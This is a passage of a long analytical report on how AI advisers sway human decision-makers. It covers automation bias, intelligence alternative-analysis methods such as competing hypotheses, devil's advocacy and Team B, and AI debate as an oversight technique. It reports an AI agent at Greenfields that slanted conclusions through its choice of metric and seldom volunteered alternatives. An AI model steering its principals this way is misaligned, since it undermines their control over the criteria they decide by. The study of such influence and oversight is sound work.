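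That last result suggests that the low stakes at Greenfields somewhat exaggerated the agent's influence. It also matters to anyone who approves recommendations, because "I don't know enough to sign this" is often the most useful thing they could say. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI system made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but attempts to strengthen their beliefs had no such effect. If the same is true at work, an adviser may find it easier to talk a decider out of her own plan than to make her more confident in it.

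None of these experiments varied commitment, task and reliance together, so the relative importance of the three is uncertain. Reliance on the adviser for an immediate decision probably matters most. In this respect, the child-welfare director is much more like the Greenfields analysts than like a voter chatting about other things. An official who has campaigned for a policy for years may be closer to the voter, at least on that policy.

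### Whether expertise protects

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and professionals show it too. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professional readers of mammograms examined cases with and without an older form of computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. A plausible reason is that the software tended to miss the same difficult cases, and experts who would have looked harder were reassured when it flagged nothing. Six readers are too few to support a general rule, but their results show that a tool can make the most skilled people, who need it least, perform worse.

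Professionals may also be worse at noticing that something has influenced them. Researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The estate agents, who averaged seven to nine years' experience, followed these prices as closely as the students did. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the estate agents largely insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgment. The Greenfields analysts' accounts fit this pattern, although nobody had asked them directly whether the AI agent influenced them.

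IT之家 reported that in the Greenfields trial, research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The trial included only 50 analysts, so a modest protective effect would have been hard to detect. Nearly a third of them had worked in analysis for two years or less, so the result applies more to ordinary professionals than to leading experts.

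Other studies do find a benefit from expertise. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 976 managers to work on business strategy with a system of several AI agents, a general chatbot or no AI. Experienced managers produced better work without becoming overconfident. Highly educated managers became more confident, but their work did not improve. Practice may teach managers which plausible plans fail, while formal education may mostly teach them to recognize well-argued plans, which AI systems are good at producing.

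Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives job applicants. Participants who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's work, and they finished less as a result. Judging participants only by how much they finished would therefore have favored those who delegated more, despite their higher risk of invalid solutions.

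Anthropic found that Claude Code users whom its classifier rated as novices achieved verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Experts also handed over more work at once, with a typical instruction setting off 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five for novices. This need not be carelessness, since experts may give clearer instructions and know when to intervene. But success here means that users achieved their goals, so the success rates don't measure whether the agent influenced those goals.

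These results conflict less if expertise mainly protects people against errors. An expert can recognize an invalid calculation because she knows what a valid one looks like. But yield per dollar is a good measure, so its use wouldn't alert her that the advice was slanted. As KIberblick points out, a review that looks only for mistakes will miss this kind of influence. To find it, she would have to ask what a competent colleague would have done differently, and the Greenfields agent seldom volunteered that information.

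### When following the advice pays

A decision-maker who resists an accurate adviser will often do worse than one who follows it. Forecasting is a good test of accuracy because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 their lead had been 20 points. A team of ten systems is probably more accurate than the single model an official is likely to consult, but few officials are professional forecasters.

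Suppose an AI adviser is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a director overrides it on 20 of them. She does well to catch six of its ten errors, but she also rejects 14 correct answers and ends up right on only 82 questions. Her overrides improve the result only if more than half of them correct mistakes. This gets harder as the adviser becomes more accurate, because there are fewer mistakes to correct.

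*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes testing whether AI recommendations improve human decisions by comparing the decisions people make with and without them. Its example is a judge deciding whether to release an arrested person or require cash bail. The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and recommendations that reduce one may increase the other. Recommendations may also fail to improve accuracy if the judge ignores them when they are correct.

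Combining people and AI can even produce worse results than either alone. In an experiment by business professors at New York University and Emory University, beauty product advertisements made entirely by AI increased clicks by 19%, while those that people created and AI then edited did worse than the ones people made by themselves (Fortune, 2025). A company that wants clicks therefore has a good reason to let AI make its advertisements without people.

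People can count clicks and check forecasts. An official who needs to know how likely a coalition is to collapse can compare an AI system's past forecasts with what happened and decide how far to trust it. The Greenfields board can't check in the same way whether productivity should have meant yield per hectare or yield per dollar. An adviser with a perfect forecasting record could tell the board what would follow from each definition, but the members would still have to decide which result they wanted.

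## Alternative analysis: the techniques and how well they work

The Greenfields board received one analysis and could not see that a different measure of productivity might have reversed its conclusion. Intelligence agencies have the same problem with their own reports, and they have tried to solve it with *alternative analysis*, methods that make analysts test or oppose their main conclusion. After the errors over Iraq, Congress passed the 2004 intelligence reform act. Section 1017 requires the director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis "as appropriate." *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes the act as a mandate for "structured analytic techniques," the step-by-step procedures that most analysts now learn in training. But section 1017 names no technique,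 and agencies adopted those that seemed sensible and did little to test them.

### A matrix of hypotheses

The best-known technique is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer, a CIA veteran, based on research into how people reason (*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, 1999). Niemoczynski (2025) writes in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* that Heuer's work is still widely influential. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer describes how analysts usually pick the answer they suspect is right and look for evidence that supports it. They find plenty, but most of it would fit other answers just as well.

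In ACH, the analyst starts by listing every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently. She then lists the evidence, including her own assumptions and anything she would expect to see but doesn't. She puts the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item fits each hypothesis. She removes items that fit all of them equally well and ranks the hypotheses, starting with the one that the least evidence conflicts with. Finally, she checks how much the ranking depends on a few items, reports the likelihood of every hypothesis, and names future events that would show she was wrong.

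Suppose the child-welfare director approved the second option in her brief, and the agency now automatically closes the lowest-scoring fifth of calls. A few months later, repeat reports about the same children are down 15%. Her AI system concludes that families are safer. But callers may have given up because the agency kept closing their calls, or a new database may be merging duplicate reports.

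| Evidence | Families are safer | Callers gave up | Database merges reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat reports fell 15% | + | + | + |
| Hospitals treated as many injured children as before | − | + | + |
| First reports about other children also fell | − | + | − |
| The fall began with the new database, a month before the new rule | − − | − − | + |
| Teachers say that calling has become pointless | 0 | + | 0 |
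| Number of minuses | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The 15% fall fits every explanation, so it can't help the director choose between them, although it is probably the headline of the system's report. The database explanation has the fewest minuses. But if the recorded start of the fall is wrong and she removes that row, the totals become 2, 0 and 1, and the best explanation is that callers gave up. She now knows to check when the fall started before she decides anything.

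The scoring is the weakest part of the method. If she had given the fall in first reports a double minus under the database explanation, the two leading explanations would have tied. Mandel and colleagues show that three analysts who agree about all the evidence can produce three different rankings just because they disagree about when to give a conflict a double minus.

Counting only the minuses also ignores supporting evidence. Suppose the early start is four times as likely if the database is responsible as if callers gave up. Suppose also that the fall in first reports and the teachers' complaints are each three times as likely if callers gave up. If the two explanations were equally likely at first and these items are independent, the odds are 3 × 3 ÷ 4, or 2.25 to 1, that callers gave up. Without the teachers' complaints, the odds would be 4 to 3 in favor of the database. ACH's count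 leaves out these complaints because they don't conflict with any explanation.

Heuer anticipated part of this criticism. He called the ranking rough and wrote that the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision. He also warned that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and the matrix can't rank a hypothesis that nobody listed.

### What the trials found

Mandel and colleagues ran the most informative test of ACH, with 50 British intelligence analysts who had 14 months' experience on average. Half, chosen at random, learned ACH and then had to use it. The others used whatever approach they liked. All 50 read about a man from an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They learned twelve facts about him, such as the language he spoke, and how common each was in each tribe. They then estimated the probability that he belonged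 to each tribe. The correct answers were about 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

The analysts who used ACH missed the correct probabilities by 26 percentage points on average, and the others by 21. Chance could explain that gap (p = 0.14), but there was no sign of the improvement that ACH's supporters expect. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

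Both groups did badly. Someone who wrote 25% for every tribe would have missed by only 13.5 points. Someone who ignored all twelve facts and copied the tribes' shares of the population would have missed by 9.5, but would have named the wrong tribe as the most likely. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same analysts' written work and found that 13 of the 25 without ACH had used the population shares, compared with only three of the 25 with it. This is probably because ACH directs attention to how well each clue fits and has no step for considering how common each possibility was to begin with. Nine of 25 analysts with ACH and eight of 24 without it chose the right tribe, which is not much better than guessing.

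The analysts who used ACH were much better at recognizing which facts were useful (a correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, compared with 0.17), but this did not make their probabilities more accurate. Only five of them ranked the tribes by conflicting evidence alone, as they had been taught, while 19 also counted supporting evidence. The trial therefore measured what analysts do after half a day of training, which should matter more to an agency deciding whether to pay for that training than what perfect use of ACH would achieve.

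Other tests of ACH also found little or no benefit. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, and found that neither made people more accurate. Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office taught, using a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. She found no significant reduction in confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) found that ACH reduced this bias only in people without an intelligence background. The professionals had shown less of it to begin with. Most of these samples were small, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit.

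Defenders of structured techniques reply that the experiments tested the wrong thing, because real analysts work in groups and aren't given the hypotheses or exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues answer that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a harder one. That is a fair reply about weighing evidence, but the tribe problem came with a complete list of hypotheses, so experiments using it could not test whether ACH helps people think of one they would have missed.

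The best evidence for the defenders is a pilot study at RAND, a research organization. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce reviewed 63 intelligence reports, 18 of which showed signs of using structured techniques. Those 18 generally covered a wider range of outcomes, while many of the others assumed that present trends would continue. Artner and colleagues did not check which reports turned out to be right, and analysts who choose such techniques may be more open-minded anyway. But a wider range of outcomes helps a decision-maker even if the probabilities are no better. The child-welfare director's main problem was that her brief left out the fourth option, and she would have been better off seeing it even with a wrong percentage beside it.

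### Correcting and averaging

Simple arithmetic improved the analysts' probabilities far more than ACH did. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which adds up to 120%. Mandel and colleagues changed such answers as little as possible to make them add up to 100%, here by taking five points off each. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. They then averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to 9 points, a total improvement of 61%. Averaging the answers of as few as three analysts achieved most of the gain from averaging.

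Part of this improvement came from how the problem was built. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, because the averages approach 25% for each tribe, which was already a fairly good answer. Unlike averaging random numbers, averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which suggests that the answers contained some real knowledge that individual mistakes had hidden.

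A market can also combine judgments, and US intelligence agencies have run an internal one in which analysts trade on forecasts. Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, defend their finding that the market was more accurate than analysts' reports. The reports seldom contained numbers, so experienced analysts had read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. Mandel (2019) favors combining forecasts but thinks this comparison warrants some skepticism. Some of the error may have come from these analysts' estimates rather than the reports, but officials who read such reports also have to guess what probabilities they imply.

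Averaging helps much less if all the analysts consulted the same AI model, and can't settle how many needless investigations are justified to find one child in danger.

### Assigned dissent

In devil's advocacy, someone builds the best case against the main conclusion and presents that case to the decision-makers. Israel made this a permanent job after October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked while Israeli military intelligence still thought war unlikely. The Agranat Commission investigated the failure, and on its recommendation the army set up a unit to challenge the intelligence directorate's assessments. The unit is nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase that roughly means "the opposite is likely."

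Fifty years later, the unit gave the right warning in the weeks before Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023. Most Israeli officials believed that September that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet in Gaza. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the unit's head argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He sent this argument to senior military and political leaders on September 21 and 26, and presented it at the directorate's annual assessment on September 26 and to the head of military intelligence the next day.

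This account relies on a letter that the officer wrote in December, when he had good reason to stress that he had been right, but the notes he cited were dated and had gone to many people. He seems to have predicted Hamas's intention without knowing the date or the plan. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) reports that many junior analysts and border sentries also raised the alarm. The Cipher Brief points out that the unit had shrunk to a handful of people, and that senior officials treated their view of Hamas as beyond question.

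Because the unit's job is to object, its warnings are easy to dismiss. Suppose the directorate is wrong in five of 100 assessments. If the unit objects to all 100, the fact that it objected doesn't change the 5% chance of error. If it objects to four of the five wrong assessments and 19 of the 95 right ones, an objection raises that chance to 4 in 23, or 17%. More than four out of five objections would still be mistaken, and a busy general might learn to ignore them. But a 17% chance of being wrong about an attack is a good reason to send more troops to the border. The unit's warnings would therefore be more informative if it could also agree with assessments after reviewing them, and if someone recorded how often its objections proved right.

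Experiments suggest that people discount assigned dissent for similar reasons. In studies published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone was assigned to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led the others to think of more and better ideas, while assigned dissent tended to make them think of further arguments for what they already believed. Assigned dissent did worse even when the group knew that the advocate really held the view she was arguing. Artner and colleagues similarly report that devil's advocacy sometimes raises confidence in the favored conclusion. A leader who has heard the opposing case may feel that he has dealt with it.

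Assigned dissent can still be better than none. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of management students work on a business case. The groups that used devil's advocacy made better recommendations than those that aimed for consensus, though the consensus groups were happier with their decisions. An organization with a sincere dissenter should probably have her make the case, but she may have good reasons to keep quiet, and an assigned advocate risks less by speaking.

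### Team B

A rival team avoids playacting, because its members can believe what they argue. The team writes its own assessment from the same evidence the official analysts have, and then the two sides defend their conclusions. The most famous case is the Team B exercise of 1976. Critics thought the CIA's estimates of Soviet nuclear forces were too complacent, and they had some grounds, since estimates in the 1960s had predicted too few missiles. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, pressed for a competing analysis. William Colby resisted the idea as CIA director, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, approved it.

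There were three outside panels. Two studied missile accuracy and air defenses, and the third, which became known as Team B, studied Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B, and its members and advisers included Paul Nitze and the young Paul Wolfowitz. The advisory board helped choose them. The panel's report states that the organizers deliberately picked people known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

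Team B concluded that the Soviet Union wanted superiority and was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the agencies had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans. It expected the Soviet air force to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. The panel found no sign that the Soviet navy had deployed a way to detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that it might have done so anyway. Casey's rule about absence of evidence would have allowed this inference, but the rule makes a claim almost impossible to refute.

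Pipes continued to defend the report. He had a point about doctrine, since Soviet officers did write about how to fight a nuclear war and the CIA's analysts may have paid too little attention to those writings. But Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat who had worked on Soviet estimates, concluded from the declassified records that nearly all of Team B's specific criticisms were wrong and that every error overstated the threat. A 1989 CIA review found that the official estimates from 1974 to 1986 had also overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its nuclear forces.

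A rival team is much less useful when an interested party picks its members. Suppose 20 of 100 qualified experts hold a grim view and the organizer chooses ten of them. Their unanimous report shows only that at least ten such experts exist, which everyone already knew. Their evidence may still be valuable, because the other side can check it, and a biased team has a strong motive to find mistakes, though it will look for them in only one direction. Nobody chose a team to argue that the estimates were too high, which turned out to be the more important error. The Senate Intelligence Committee made a related complaint in 1978, that the panel represented only one segment of opinion.

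A president could have dealt with this by appointing a second rival team with the opposite leaning or by letting someone with no stake in the answer choose the members. He would also have needed to compare both sides' forecasts with later events. Instead, the exercise leaked to the press within weeks, and opponents of arms control used it to argue their case.

### The reviews before Abbottabad

Independent reviewers can check a judgment without having to oppose it. In the spring of 2011, the CIA had a strong but circumstantial case that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. The agency had already asked several groups to look for flaws. Days before the raid, Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, had a small team that included people who had not helped build the case go over the evidence again. They considered other explanations, such as someone else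 hiding there, but found none that fit better. Their estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there ranged from about 40% to 60%. Leiter told President Obama that even 40% was far better than anything the government had had in ten years.

Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, explained why his estimate was only 60% when the head of the bin Laden unit's was 95%. He said they had the same information, but people who had recently caught terrorists were more confident than those who had been through the failure over Iraq. Morell told Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraq's weapons had been stronger than this one. His explanation was probably the most useful thing anyone said about the spread, because it showed Obama that waiting for his advisers to share their evidence would not bring their estimates together.

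Obama decided to treat the odds as even. The average of 95%, 60% and 40% is 65%. He needed to know whether using one of these numbers rather than another would change his decision. If he thought a raid was justified at anything above one chance in three, he could have approved it on the lowest estimate and ignored the disagreement. If he needed 50%, the disagreement mattered, because the lowest estimate fell short. Bin Laden was there, but this doesn't prove that the most confident adviser had the best estimate, since events with a 40% chance often happen.

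The reviewers left the decision to the president more clearly than Team B did. They reported how sure they were and did not try to settle what the government should do. But they arrived when the helicopters were nearly ready, so they could affect only whether he said yes or no. A review of the options would have had to start weeks earlier.

### Multiple advocacy

The political scientist Alexander George wanted to build disagreement into the whole process. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he proposed that advisers who really favored different policies should argue for them in front of the president, who would then choose. He thought this would work only if the advocates had roughly equal resources, including information, staff, status and skill at argument; if the president or a close aide took part and supervised the process; and if there was enough time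 for a real debate.

George gave much of the work to a manager he called a custodian. The custodian strengthens the weaker advocates, brings in new ones for options that nobody is defending, and arranges independent checks when everyone relies on the same information. The custodian must not push their own policy. Kissinger's role under Nixon shows why this matters. He screened the agencies' recommendations while holding firm views about what Nixon should do.

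In the same issue of the journal, I. M. Destler replied that the system had limits and drawbacks. Debate takes time, and more participants mean more leaks. A president may not want a debate, and nobody can force him to listen. Advisers may also strike a bargain before they reach him, as Helms had wanted the CIA and the military to do over the Vietnam count. The neutral manager is the hardest part to supply, since someone with daily access to the president will usually have opinions and be tempted to use that access to promote them. Equal resources can also make a bad option look better than it should by giving it a good staff.

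Even so, multiple advocacy addresses a weakness that the other techniques mostly do not. ACH and devil's advocacy usually start from a question and a conclusion that someone else has supplied, while George's manager is responsible for noticing which options have no defender. In the hotline case, the manager would have found someone to argue that a low score should never remove a call from the investigation list. Multiple advocacy would take far too much time and effort for routine decisions, and George did not expect presidents to use it for everything.

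### When a language model runs the techniques

Many analysts consider structured techniques too slow, a complaint Artner and colleagues heard in nearly all their interviews. A language model can fill in a matrix in seconds, but slowness is not the only difficulty. Researchers have begun to build and test tools that apply language models to these techniques. Schlickenmaier argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, published in the CIA's journal, that generative AI is increasing the pressure for radical change in intelligence work.

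*Before the Action* (2026) tests how well 15 models propose hypotheses in 988 cases. Each model answers both directly and after choosing from a library of 12 techniques adapted from intelligence work, including ACH, brainstorming and building a chronology. Another AI model compares the results, and the researchers check its verdicts against human preferences. This is a reasonable way to judge whether hypotheses are plausible and well supported, but it can't replace checking which ones were true. The AI judge might also rate a matrix highly simply because it looks thorough. A version of the tribe problem, with known probabilities, would take little effort to run on a model and would test accuracy directly.

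*GroundWork* (2026) gives the person more to do. In its intelligence example, the analyst writes two competing judgments about the next five years, and the system then helps her evaluate both against a collection of documents. The paper tests the system with worked scenarios and expert feedback, which show that it meets a need professionals recognize but not that it improves their judgments. The order of work is still promising, because the analyst commits to the alternatives before the model can suggest which ones matter. Heuer called the marks in a matrix a "shorthand representation" of the reasoning behind them, and a director who receives a finished matrix from a model hasn't done that reasoning.

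Chiang and colleagues (2024) found signs that groups relied on an AI recommendation more appropriately when a language model played devil's advocate against it. But this is assigned dissent in its purest form, because the model will argue for any position. As at Greenfields, the strength of its case is little evidence of which side is right, so the useful parts are the facts and options that a person can check.

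The director could ask a model from a different company to run ACH on the drop in repeat reports. She should give it the hotline records and the hospital figures but not her own system's conclusion, and ask for explanations before scores. To review her original decision, she would have to give the model the agency's aims and ask it to propose options. If she gave it only the six-page brief, it could carefully compare the three options there and never mention the fourth.

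## Ways of presenting AI advice that leave the choice with the human

A devil's advocate or a rival model usually starts work after the brief is written. The agency could also change what its AI system shows the child-welfare director, and when. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, mostly on small problems with known answers, such as guessing the price of a house. The director's decision about hotline calls has no known answer, but it can still illustrate how much control over the framing each design would give back to her.

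### A written view before the advice

In the simplest design, the director writes down her view and her criteria before she opens the six-page brief. Suppose she writes that she would accept nine needless investigations to find one child in danger, and that she would rather leave every call to a screener than close any automatically. The brief recommends automatic closure, so she will notice that signing it means changing her mind. This design gives her back control of the criteria, but she still hasn't heard of the fourth option, which is to use scores only to add calls to the investigation list.

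*Cognitive forcing* techniques make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that these techniques reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did, although people trusted and liked the system less. People who enjoy mental effort benefited most. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

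Deciding before seeing an AI's advice may take people longer and make their final answers less accurate. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which some of 70 physicians diagnosed cases before seeing an AI system's opinion, while the others saw it first. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI opinion and 82% after, compared with 85% for those who saw it first. They also took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds compared with 631). Chance could explain the differences between the groups in overall score and time. But physicians who saw the AI opinion first did 9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, a difference less easily explained by chance (p = 0.026). The AI system alone scored at least as well as either group, so the physicians had little to gain by resisting its advice.

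The written answers also showed what the advice had changed. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI opinion and fell in 12. An agency can't score its directors' decisions as easily, but if it recorded their first views, it could at least count how often the advice changed those views and in which direction.

The director should not show the AI system her note until it has given its advice. The physicians pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyze each case independently first. In a sample of 58 cases, the system's list included all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the system had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. Many of these second opinions therefore probably repeated, in part, what the physician had already written.

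People give up stated views easily, as the Greenfields analysts did, and recording a view may not prevent this. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In some sessions, each person recorded an answer and then heard a single AI adviser argue for a side the researchers had assigned. When the person was right and the adviser argued the wrong side, 49% kept the right answer. When the person was wrong and the adviser argued the right side, 75% switched. People were therefore somewhat more likely to accept a true argument than a false one. Persuasion doesn't explain all of the switching, since about 10% of people who were right dropped their answer even when the adviser agreed with them.

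Advice doesn't always change people's choices. In an experiment described in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first stated a preference and then discussed it with ChatGPT or another person. Participants preferred the AI advice, but neither kind changed what people did with the money. Changes in opposite directions could have canceled out if the advisers didn't all favor the same side. But people probably also know what their own money is worth to them better than they know whether a medical claim is true. If so, a written record may protect the director's aims better than it protects her beliefs about the facts. She should be willing to change her preferred option when the brief contains new facts, but if her nine needless investigations have become three, she should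 ask herself why.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, point out another drawback. People who have already answered tend to interpret the AI output in light of their answer, and the system's analysis stays separate from their own.

### Evidence for each option and no recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed *evaluative AI*, in which the system need not recommend anything. The person deciding picks a possibility to consider, and the system gives the evidence for and against it. The director would see the best case for and against each of her three options, and she could ask about an option of her own. She, rather than the system, would rank the options, and she would have some control over what to explore.

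Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled test of this idea. They measured how strongly each clue supported a hypothesis with a quantity called the weight of evidence:

log [P(clue if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(clue if it is false)].

A clue has a weight of zero if it is equally likely whether or not a hypothesis is true. If old houses are four times as common among cheap houses as among others, an old house's age counts in favor of a low price. The 302 participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, and the AI model was wrong about half of them.

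| What participants saw | Agreed with a wrong prediction | Disagreed with a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% |
| The evidence for the prediction, but not the prediction | 54% | 41% |
| The evidence for and against every price | 53% | 24% |

Seeing the evidence for every price took participants no more time than seeing a prediction, and it made their probabilities more accurate. But the gain in accuracy depends on how often the model was wrong. Compared with a recommendation, the full evidence reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points and with correct ones by about 7. If those rates held for a more accurate model, people would get more answers right with the recommendation once the model was right more than about three-quarters of the time.

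Evidence can also mislead people when the AI makes no recommendation. For one house, nearly all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and participants chose medium, but the true price was high. Holmberg and colleagues observe that in evaluative AI, the human usually plays no part in producing the evidence. The director's system could give her a balanced page on each option and still take all its evidence from the hotline database.

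Among specialists, the evidence for leaving out recommendations is weaker. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested 35 clinicians on simulated cases of badly injured children. A display that organized the patient's information did not significantly improve their decisions. When the display also gave a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times those without AI, and decisions took no longer. Chance could explain the difference between the two displays, so the study doesn't show which was better. The clinicians often answered before the recommendation appeared, and they changed only 11% of their first answers. One surgical resident noticed that even a summary could put "emphasis on the wrong piece of information."

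Accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure, because a recommendation can change how people decide without changing how often they are right. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, some with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same whether people had a recommendation, evidence alone or no AI. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say yes, while those who explored the evidence without one kept roughly the same standard as people without AI.

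Suppose two screeners each handle 100 calls about children in danger and 100 about children who are safe. One misses 31 of the children in danger and investigates 7 safe families, while the other misses 7 and investigates 31. Both are right on 81% of calls and distinguish danger from safety equally well, but the second requires less evidence before investigating. The shifts that Benk and Miller found were smaller than this, and a lower standard may sometimes be better. Still, how much evidence to require is the director's choice, and a change in screen design could alter that standard without affecting her agency's accuracy figures.

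Giving people tools to explore alternatives did not remove the shift if the recommendation stayed on the screen, and neither did knowledge of the task. But decisions took longer without the recommendation. Participants spent 48.5 seconds per decision with evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with a simple recommendation. If the time needed by a reviewer who now has 12 minutes for each of 40 proposals a day increased by the same proportion, she would take 20 minutes for each, or more than 13 hours a day.

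### A second AI on the other side

In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is wrong half the time. The director with one brief is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy, although her adviser is presumably right more often.

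In a debate, a second system would argue against automatic closure. It might point out that some calls score low because screeners used to investigate them and help the families. The director could then ask how many of the lowest-scoring calls screeners had investigated. Debate would give her some of the evidence that her first adviser left out, but she would still be deciding the same question unless a debater challenged it.

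Early results on debate were mixed. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. Training or selecting debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that without such a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly. Carro, Mester and colleagues summarize this history in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Single advisers did worse than debate in the early experiments, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the human judges' errors to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a finding that judges agreed more with stronger single advisers and became less accurate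 as a result.

In newer experiments with people, debate improved accuracy more than a single adviser did. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate but fell from 61% to 60% with a single adviser. Each task took about 11 minutes. Carro and colleagues tested people on unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half to start with a false general belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser left it near 50%. However, 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but chance could easily explain that result.

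Comparing debate with an adviser that is wrong half the time also makes debate look better than it might in practice. In Rahman and colleagues' figures, people ended up right about 84% of the time when the single adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates held, a single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would beat debate's 70% accuracy. Debate is more useful when the decider doesn't know how reliable her adviser is, or when the adviser may be biased in a way that accuracy figures wouldn't show.

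Having an AI model judge the debate would save the director time, but Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% and appeared to reduce Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which studies debate as a way to train models, cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

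### Why two models may not be two advisers

In both Rahman's and Carro's experiments, the debaters were two copies of the same model. Copies can argue opposite sides, but they have the same training and will tend to miss the same things. If neither copy thinks of the fourth option, the director will hear a good debate about the second option but no mention of the fourth.

Models from different companies are more alike than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas for human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If n advisers are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

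n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent advisers. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent advisers, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

Using better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. If each model had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have picked the same one a third of the time, but they agreed much more often. Models from the same developer agreed more, and so did more accurate models.

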